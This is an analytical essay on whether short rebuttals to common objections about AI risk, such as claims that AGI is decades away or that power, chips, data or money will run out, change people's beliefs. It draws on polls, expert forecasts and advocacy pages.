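# Do short rebuttals to common objections change beliefs about AI risk?

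## What short rebuttals are and what it means for one to work

A short rebuttal replies to one objection and takes from a few seconds to about five minutes to read or hear. An objection is any claim that someone offers as a reason not to worry about advanced artificial intelligence, whether or not the claim is right. Campaigners and educators publish many short rebuttals, mostly as lists of questions and answers. Showing that a rebuttal changes readers' minds requires different evidence from showing that it is correct.

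A typical exchange appears on PauseAI's page *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*. PauseAI is a volunteer campaign that wants governments to halt the development of ever more powerful AI. The objection is that progress is slower than some people predict and that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) is still far away. PauseAI replies in three sentences that progress has been rapid, and exponential in many subfields; that exact predictions are hard, but continued progress makes powerful AI inevitable at some point; and that safety research needs ample time even if that point is distant.

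The first of those sentences disputes the objection, while the last grants it for the sake of argument and denies that it is a reason to relax. A reader could be convinced by the last sentence and decide that the problem deserves attention now, while still believing that AGI is fifty years off. Another reader could accept that progress is fast and remain unconcerned. Whether the reply worked therefore depends on what it was supposed to change.

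The word "inevitable" in the middle sentence shows how a rebuttal can persuade readers without leaving them with an accurate belief. PauseAI also says in its *FAQ* that AGI is not inevitable, because it depends on very expensive engineers and an unbroken supply of complex hardware. The two statements are consistent if "inevitable" in the first means "inevitable unless somebody stops it". A hurried reader could miss that condition and end up believing a stronger claim than PauseAI does.

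AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control that is comparably severe. The version for newcomers in *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, can be summarized as two claims: many experts expect AI far more capable than humans soon, and there is a good chance that people won't be able to control it. The objection "it is decades away" denies the "soon" in the first claim. This is an objection about timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

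An infrastructure limit is a shortage of electricity, chips, data or money that might slow or stop AI progress. People usually cite one as a reason to think that advanced AI will take a long time to arrive or will never arrive. AISafety.info, a site with introductory answers on the subject, bases its case for an earlier arrival on exponential growth in investment, hardware quality and software efficiency. A severe enough limit would end at least some of that growth. Neither kind of objection bears on the second claim, which is about control.

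### Five things a rebuttal might change

A researcher who wants to know what a reply did to its reader could measure any of these:

- Belief in the objection. Does the reader still agree that advanced AI is decades away?
- p(doom), the probability a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe, as the survey question defines it. According to PauseAI, estimates among AI safety researchers run from 2% to 97%.
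- Concern, meaning how worried a person says they are, usually on a numbered scale.
- Support for a policy, such as a pause in development or compulsory safety standards.
- Behaviour. PauseAI asks the people it convinces to write letters, join protests and give money.

Persuading a reader that advanced AI could arrive sooner often won't persuade her that it is dangerous, as some made-up numbers show. A reader might give advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 and, if it does arrive, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Her p(doom) for 2045 is the product of the two, 0.2%. If a rebuttal persuades her to raise the 10% to 60%, her p(doom) rises to 1.2%. She no longer believes that "it is decades away", but she still thinks AI is close to harmless because the rebuttal didn't address her reasons for expecting people to keep it under control. A second reader who starts with the same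 timeline but gives catastrophe a 50% chance if advanced AI arrives would go from 5% to 30% after the same change in timeline.

The date in the question also matters. If the researcher had asked about catastrophe at any time in the future, the first reader might have given nearly the same answer before and after reading the rebuttal, because she never doubted that advanced AI would come eventually.

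People can be more or less concerned about AI than their p(doom) suggests. Someone who puts extinction at 3% may be very worried because 3% is high for such an outcome, while someone who puts it at 30% may have got used to the idea. Pollsters often don't separate the two measures. Monmouth University asked Americans in early 2023 how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were very or somewhat worried. David Moss of the think tank Rethink Priorities objected, in the discussion under Moss and Sleegers's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), that a question like this mixes how worried people feel with how likely they think the outcome is. When his team asked directly for the probability of extinction, the median answer was 15%. Around 30% of people answered between 0 and 4%, and 13% answered zero.

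Support for AI policies depends on more than how much people worry about risk. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September survey of 2,051 adults. Yet very few want to stop AI completely, partly because they think the country has to compete with China and because they hope for medical discoveries.

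People can also support AI safety standards without worrying much about extinction. In the September poll reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 25% of adults had little or no concern that AI could threaten human survival, but 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Those two groups add up to 111%, so at least 11% of adults must have been in both. A campaigner for safety standards may not need to convince people of the extinction risk first.

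Acting on a view takes more effort than stating it in a survey, so a researcher who measures only stated support does not learn whether any readers acted on it, for example by writing a letter.

### Which objections people give

A rebuttal can only dislodge an objection that somebody holds. The most direct evidence on which objections people hold comes from Rethink Priorities in 2023. In May of that year, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company leaders, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A few days later, Rethink Priorities polled US adults on the statement and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed (Jamie E and Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*).

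To find out why people disagreed, Moss and Sleegers recruited 1,101 new American respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked them about the same statement and had them explain their answers in their own words. Of these respondents, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and Moss then reviewed and recoded the comments. A comment could count under more than one theme, or under none.

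| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too weak today, or the danger is far in the future |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it or switch it off |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a great deal of good |
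| Not capable | 5.0% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or autonomy to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

Timelines were therefore a common reason for disagreeing, though far fewer people cited them than cited other priorities. The "not yet" group was about 74 people, or 7% of everyone who took the survey. Others may have shared the view without mentioning it, and the researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 7.9% for "not yet", but in the full results that is the share who raised both "not yet" and "other priorities".

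Infrastructure limits, such as shortages of electricity, chips, data or money, did not come up often enough to be one of the eight themes. This is decent evidence about what people thought in 2023, but weak evidence about what they think now. Data centres had become prominent in major midterm races by October 2026, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, so more people may now be thinking about power supplies. But people can dislike a data centre without thinking that the electricity will run out.

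The "not yet" comments are mixed. Some respondents gave a rough date, in one case beyond the next century. Others described the AI they knew, and one of them could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Moss and Sleegers were struck by how many people treated the weakness of current systems as reason enough, without saying how fast those systems would improve. A reply about the pace of progress supplies the step these people skipped. It may be less persuasive to someone who has considered the pace and still thinks the risk is a century away.

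The top theme also needs care, because the statement's wording probably inflated it. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents simply wrote that AI is not as bad as nuclear war. Some of them might still favour action on AI. But many comments raised problems the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change, and the theme was much more common among younger respondents (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). The theme also overlaps with timelines, because one reason to put another problem first is that it is already here. The campaign group ControlAI seems to have this overlap in mind, since its suggested answer to "We have more immediate problems" in *Handling Common Reactions* begins with how soon the heads of AI companies expect AGI.

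Prolific users are not representative of the country, and Moss and Sleegers did not weight their results to correct for this. The median age of the people who disagreed was 30. A deeper problem is that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations of a view they hold for other reasons, or may be one of several reasons that would each be enough. Moss and Sleegers warn that respondents might go on objecting after someone had overcome the objection they named. For example, a person who gives up "not yet" can fall back on "we will control it". A researcher who measured only belief in the first objection would then record a success, but might find no effect if they measured concern instead. Moss and Sleegers suggested experiments that present people with answers to their misconceptions and measure the effect.

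### American opinion in autumn 2026

Such experiments would now draw on a public that is already uneasy about AI. In the October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (reported by the Los Angeles Times). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Roughly 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

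Poll answers depend a lot on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. He included only surveys with randomly recruited samples. More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five, but the size of the gap varied with the answers offered. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

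Roser also cites Quinnipiac's September question about human survival, on which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He reads the combined 73% as the share who believe that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Moss's complaint about Monmouth applies here too, since the question was about concern. A poll about likelihood from the same month had somewhat different results. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, and according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

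High worry makes a rebuttal harder to test, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. Quinnipiac's scale has four levels, and 38% of adults already choose the highest, so no message can raise their answer. Another 35% can move up only one level. Scored from 1 to 4, the answers average about 3.0. If a message moved one in ten of the people below the top up by one level, the average would rise by about 0.06, which a small study could easily miss.

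The ceiling is partly due to the scale, because a very concerned person can become more concerned and a finer scale might register the change. The audience may also contribute to it. Quinnipiac took its September poll after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, and people who have just heard several warnings may learn little from another.

General worry about AI also includes concerns other than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which troubled them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still think that machines beyond human control are a fantasy or a century away, so a rebuttal is as relevant to that person as to someone who isn't worried about AI.

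The other outcomes leave more room for change. A p(doom) scale runs to 100%, and the median answer in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll was 15%. Belief in the objection has the most room to change, provided that the researcher recruits people who hold it. In the 2023 sample, 74 of the 1,101 respondents raised the "not yet" objection. A reply that persuaded a third of them would have changed the minds of about 25 people, or 2% of the whole sample.

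## How advocacy material answers the claim that advanced AI is far off

At least six published sets of replies address the claim that advanced AI is far off, and they were written for quite different readers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 objections and answers most of them in a few sentences each. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, hoped to persuade other AI researchers. He likens people who deny the risk to people who deny climate change, but he accepts that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because nobody can yet test such a system. PauseAI's page condenses a later article, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, for the general public.

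AISafety.info grew out of Stampy, a question-and-answer project that Rob Miles and his team publicised in *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a discussion thread for people who worried that their questions would seem stupid. ControlAI's page gives supporters tips and ready-made lines to use in conversation. Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, wrote *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* for people who had told him not to worry. He published it in July 2024 while leading an international scientific report on AI safety. The whole essay takes far longer than five minutes to read, but each objection has its own short section.

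The newest set of answers is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky say in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that they have done technical research on the problem, Soares since 2013 and Yudkowsky since 2001.

| Replies by | Intended reader | What they concede about timing | Main support | Use of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
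| Yampolskiy | AI researchers | There may be no obvious path from current AI to AGI | Safety work may take even longer than AGI | Little, on timing |
| PauseAI | General public | Exact predictions are hard | Fast progress, without figures | None |
| AISafety.info | Newcomers | Forecasts are speculative and come from a biased selection of people | A list of forecasts, most with dates | The whole answer rests on them |
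| ControlAI | Supporters preparing to talk to others | Nothing | Progress in code and maths; analogies with computers and flight | Heads of AI companies |
| Bengio | People who think there is no need to worry | Progress could stall for decades | Benchmark scores from 2000 to 2024 | Researchers' surprise at ChatGPT |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Readers of the book | Nobody knows the date | Forecasts that were too slow; analogies with nuclear weapons and flight | Examples of people who got it wrong |

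Most of these replies also refer readers to other sources for the full argument. PauseAI links to AISafety.info, Bengio points to the international report, and Soares and Yudkowsky point to chapters of their book. Readers who don't follow these references have to take some premises on trust.

### "It is decades away"

This objection combines a factual claim (AGI will not arrive for decades) with an inference (nobody needs to act yet). A reply can dispute either.

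AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* appears to dispute the claim that advanced AI is far off. It cites more than a dozen forecasts from researchers, forecasting groups and mathematical models, and concludes that human-level AI will probably arrive in the reader's lifetime. But a person who says "decades away" could accept that conclusion without changing her mind. In the largest survey cited, machine learning researchers in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When asked about all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave even odds only by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view.

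The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a panel surveyed in April and May. The survey used a strict definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, is 2047.

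Those years apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. So in spring 2026 "decades away" was a mainstream expert view, but "centuries away" was not.

Half a year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. All of them now expect that, some time in 2027, a company will probably have AI good enough to replace its human AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities,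 which estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and it guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because AI can replace researchers inside one company well before a panel agrees that it can do every office job cheaply. But the panel was also too cautious about the near future. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel did, but it doesn't justify campaigners stating 2027 as fact. The claim that AGI may be decades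 away is still defensible, though it is much harder to defend saying that it definitely is.

Bengio argues more against the inference that governments can wait if AGI is far off. He says they should start now because nobody knows when AGI will emerge, and because laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take many years, if not decades, to set up. Yampolskiy adds that safety techniques could take even longer to develop than superintelligence, so the extra time would be useful and not a reason to wait.

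This argument holds even if the reader doesn't change her timeline. Someone who accepts the panel's figures still faces roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years, which is not long to establish a treaty. The argument's weak point is its assumption that early work will be useful. Bengio's opponents also say that nobody can know what AGI will look like, and he replies that it might need only "some trick on top of current methods". If it needs something quite different, rules written for today's systems may not fit. Yampolskiy answers the similar complaint that safety research can't be done yet by pointing to the many papers that he and others have published. Those papers show that people can do the research now, but its results may not apply to later systems.

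PauseAI's reply uses both approaches, but it is wrong to infer "inevitable" from rapid progress. Progress could stop, or it could continue without AI ever reaching a given level. If AI closed half of the remaining distance to some ceiling each year, it would keep improving, to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, without ever passing the ceiling. Whether it reached human level would depend on where the ceiling is, which the growth rate doesn't determine.

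AI does seem unlikely to stall below human level. Bengio points out that computers already surpass people at many specialised tasks and that science gives no reason to think humans are the peak of intelligence. If PauseAI added this separate premise, it could call powerful AI "likely if development continues". It doesn't need a stronger claim, because a substantial chance of powerful AI is enough to support its last sentence, that safety research needs ample time.

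ControlAI's suggested line about timing has a different defect, which is that it is already out of date or soon will be. ControlAI suggests supporters say that the biggest AI companies are "probably 2-3 years away" from AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence at most tasks. The page doesn't date that estimate, so a supporter who reads it out in 2028 will still be saying 2 to 3 years. A listener who heard the same line two years earlier could fairly conclude that such AI is always 2 to 3 years away. AISafety.info labels its forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, "as of July 2025". Those forecasts go out of date just as fast, but readers can see how old they are.

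### "It is hype, and progress has stalled"

Companies can exaggerate what AI does while AI keeps improving, so the claims that AI is overhyped and that advanced AI is far off need separate answers. Writers who reply to this objection usually grant that AI is overhyped. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* acknowledges inflated valuations and products that are AI in name only, but argues that hype and real breakthroughs coexist. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an excerpt from a forthcoming book, concedes that AI's most enthusiastic boosters overstate its abilities. To get past the argument over hype, it proposes asking what AI can actually do and how quickly that is changing.

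ControlAI relies on statements from company leaders, even though the sceptic's complaint is that these leaders have a financial reason to exaggerate. Soares and Yudkowsky use such statements more carefully. They cite the leading companies' stated aim of building smarter-than-human AI, and the fact that Microsoft, Amazon and Google each planned to spend $75 billion to $100 billion on data centres in 2025. They conclude only that the companies are trying as hard as they can, and say outright that none of this means success is close.

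Forecasters' track records are better evidence than their job titles. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more.

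The replies use trends to dispute the claim that progress has stalled. Bengio argues that scores on a range of tests rose steadily from 2000 to 2024 and that many passed human level. He warns against talking as though AI will stay at its current level, but admits that further progress could take decades. He also concedes that chatbots reason and plan less well than people, which was a fair description in mid-2024 but now concedes too much to sceptics. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now carry out long chains of reasoning, which critics used to say they couldn't do. It concludes only that researchers may overcome other limits too.

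AI progress has shown little sign of a stall since then. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

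Forecasters as a group have expected slower progress than occurred, but Todd's "almost everyone" slightly overstates this for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent in another survey expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. Those respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

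A campaigner can also dispute the inference, by arguing that the danger doesn't depend on language models. Soares and Yudkowsky say that they wrote their book about superintelligence, whichever approach produces it. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* makes the same case from the position of someone who expects language models to level off: most arguments for AI risk are older than these models. This is a sound reply to "AI is safe because chatbots have peaked". It comes at a price, because if researchers need a new approach then AGI is probably further off, and the campaigner has given up the claim that it is soon. (Running out of electricity, chips or money would be a different reason for a stall.)

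### "Past predictions failed"

Sceptics have good evidence for the claim that advanced AI is far off. The researchers who coined "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference told their funder to expect a significant advance from ten men working for two months. For a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala, who worked at two institutes concerned about AI risk, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

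A newer example circulated in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The American opinion site Townhall reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) that he now calls that prediction "way early". Cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who did nothing but interpret scans. Townhall concludes that politicians, who know even less than Hinton, should not rush into sweeping rules.

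PauseAI mentions failed predictions in its summary of what sceptics say, but its reply only asserts that progress has been rapid. ControlAI and the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answer with predictions that were wrong because they were too pessimistic about technology. ControlAI's list, meant for people who call AI risk science fiction, includes the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who declared long-distance flight by machine impossible in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. The website's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* adds that Wilbur Wright had once despaired of anyone achieving powered flight within a thousand years. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues from such cases that key technologies often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists at the centre of the work.

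These stories show that an expert's confidence that something is far off can be badly wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen as cases where the doubters were wrong. Enthusiasts have also been wrong many times, including at the 1956 conference.

The book's website also cites Metaculus forecasts, in which the predicted date of the first truly general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It presents this as evidence that fast progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters. The series ends at a point that suits this interpretation, since the date later stopped falling steadily. An earlier version of AISafety.info's answer gave the Metaculus date as 2031 in June 2024, and by July 2025 it was back at 2033. AISafety.info presents the forecast as informed opinion, while the book's website presents its swings as proof that informed opinion is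 unreliable. A reader who sees both may doubt a forecast that moved by 16 years between 2021 and 2023.

The better reply is that the forecasts are bad, but their failure isn't evidence that AGI will come late. If experts can't predict the date, AGI could come later than they say or sooner. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away. They conclude that people have to be able to act without knowing the date.

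That conclusion depends on an assumption about how much would be lost by acting too early. Uncertainty easily justifies modest preparation, such as designing safety tests or drafting a law. It is a weaker argument for halting AI development, because a halt that comes thirty years early would mean giving up a great deal. Soares and Yudkowsky want an aggressive international response now, and they justify it by stating that smarter-than-human AI is known to be lethally dangerous. The page on timing doesn't give readers who doubt that claim a reason to accept it.

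Some sceptics go further and accuse forecasters of never admitting a failure. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that they just move the date and insist that they are still right, citing the *AI 2027* group as the example. The group has moved its dates. In its April 2025 scenario, AI reached superintelligence in 2027. At the end of that December, the group's model gave a date of 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, and November's update brought them forward much further.

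But the group also publishes its forecasting errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues admitted an error in the other direction, since even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report. Forecasts like these can be proved wrong, and some were. The complaint applies much better to PauseAI's claim "inevitable at some point", because no delay could refute it.

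The sceptics' own record is mixed. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI were wrong and gave AI companies free publicity. But he had also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whom Todd counts among the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found overconfidence on all sides. He had asked people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, and on one question the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

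### The sceptical case in late 2026

Sceptics can now accept that AI is capable and improving quickly, and still argue that it is changing society slowly. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life are. Todd agrees that AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment, though he notes that most forecasters didn't expect any by now. Radiology is an example of slow change. By Hinton's count about a hundred AI systems for reading scans have federal approval, and radiologists still have jobs. If the rest of society adopts AI at that speed, people may have years to notice and correct problems, whenever AGI arrives.

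Philosophers have started to set out such arguments more rigorously. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three that are common in the press. The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and the Argument from Human Frailty is that the danger lies in people's failings. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which is the closest to Hanania's point, is that people would have opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. It could hold even if AGI arrives in 2027, if the opportunities come early enough and somebody takes them.

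How soon advanced AI arrives depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport objects that nearly all believers in superintelligence, when pressed, give the same account, in which an AI slightly smarter than people builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still. Bengio defends a version of this account. He argues that an AI would only need to match the best researchers at AI research, even if it fell short of people in other areas, and that one company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. This would not require hospitals or law firms to adopt AI first, so slow adoption in the wider economy would be little reassurance.

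METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which gives this story some evidence it lacked when Bengio wrote. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times the historical pace. That is far from a runaway process, but it is too large for self-improvement to be dismissed as pure speculation. A campaigner answering Hanania would have to argue this point, but the replies on timing from PauseAI, AISafety.info and ControlAI leave it out.

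## How the material answers claims that power, chips, data or money will run out

Someone can accept that AI has improved quickly and still expect it to stall, because the improvement has depended on a rapid expansion of hardware that can't go on for ever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a sceptic with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues more generally that whatever looks exponential eventually meets limits, and that AI will soon meet several, including limits on computing power and data. It concludes that the risk is smaller than it seems and that people have more time to adapt.

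The argument has four main versions:

- Electricity. Utilities can't build power stations and grid connections as fast as AI companies want to open data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs.
- Chips. Factories can't make enough of the specialised processors that AI needs.
- Training data. AI companies will use up the human-written text from which their models learn.
- Money. Investors will stop paying before AI earns enough to repay them. This is usually what people mean when they call AI a bubble.

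Text could literally run out, unlike chips and electricity, which factories and power stations keep producing. The worry about chips and electricity is that supply will grow too slowly.

### What it takes to train a model

During training, a model learns patterns from data through an enormous number of small calculations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the total for a recent leading model at about 1 followed by 26 zeros. To finish in a reasonable time, companies divide the work among hundreds of thousands of chips. Training the final version of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies use many times more computing power on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run.

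Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated future power needs in its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* It started from a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 2030 model would need 5,000 times as much as Meta's. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats to double that saving, and training runs to last three times as long. Power would then need to rise only about 200-fold, to some 6 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023.

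At that scale, companies can no longer rent spare chips and have to wait for someone to build what they need. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the waits:

| What has to happen | A company's investment in computing | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
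| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing hardware adds roughly a year to the wait. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits delay investment too. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of hardware around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer waits to push that to around 2035. Five years is a long delay for anyone who expects AGI this decade, but OpenAI would still get the hardware under this forecast.

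### Few short replies exist

PauseAI's page of rebuttals answers six objections, none of them about electricity, chips, data or money. Limits on these resources would even support PauseAI's claim that AGI is not inevitable.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses these claims in *But won’t we run out of data*. The page's answer begins "Probably not" and covers data, power and funding, but not a shortage of chips.

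A campaigner can argue that the limit is further away than the sceptic thinks, that better methods will get more from the same hardware, or that AI may become dangerous before the limit matters. The book's website mainly uses the second argument. It says that people learn from far less data than AI does and run on about 100 watts, so general intelligence can't require vast amounts of data or power. It also says that running out of data would delay companies only until they invent methods that need less.

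The human example shows that such methods are possible, but not how long they take to invent, which could be two years or fifty. It is a good answer to sceptics who think advanced AI is impossible, but a poor one to those who think it is far off. The page also cites researchers' good record of overcoming obstacles and the hundreds of billions of dollars a year they now have to spend on them. That is a reason to expect success, but not by any particular date.

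On funding, the website compares today with the "AI winters" between the 1970s and the 1990s, when governments grew tired of paying for AI that didn't work. Private investors pay now, and ChatGPT brought in $3.7 billion in 2024. But that figure is revenue, and the page doesn't give the costs. Private investors can lose patience too. The page acknowledges that AI could hit "some sort of wall" and give humanity a respite, so it doesn't rule out the sceptic's main point.

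### Electricity and local opposition

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that by 2030 a company could probably train a model using 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took to train. It expected the supply of electricity to be the first obstacle to larger training runs, and the supply of chips to be the next.

By the end of 2025 its researchers were less worried about electricity. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), they argued that power shortages would add months to construction times, not years. They assumed that American AI would need 100 gigawatts by 2030. Two manufacturers plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then, though they sell to all kinds of customers worldwide. The grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours. One study found that data centres could use 76 gigawatts of it if they cut their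 yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made when overall demand peaks. Companies can afford to pay extra for electricity because the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as the power.

Companies have largely behaved as this argument predicts. According to Ostrovsky, they couldn't get enough grid connections, so they turned to generating power on site, mostly from gas. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But much of the announced capacity isn't running yet. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 for 2029.

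Sceptics are right that a shortage of power is holding companies back in some places. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, attributes the shortage more to local bottlenecks than to a global lack of electricity.

A company can't overcome local opposition so easily by paying more for electricity. In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, blocked a small data centre less than two weeks after residents learned of it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). It also reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of the year, and that more than 300 local governments have banned or paused construction. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment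 for the third quarter.

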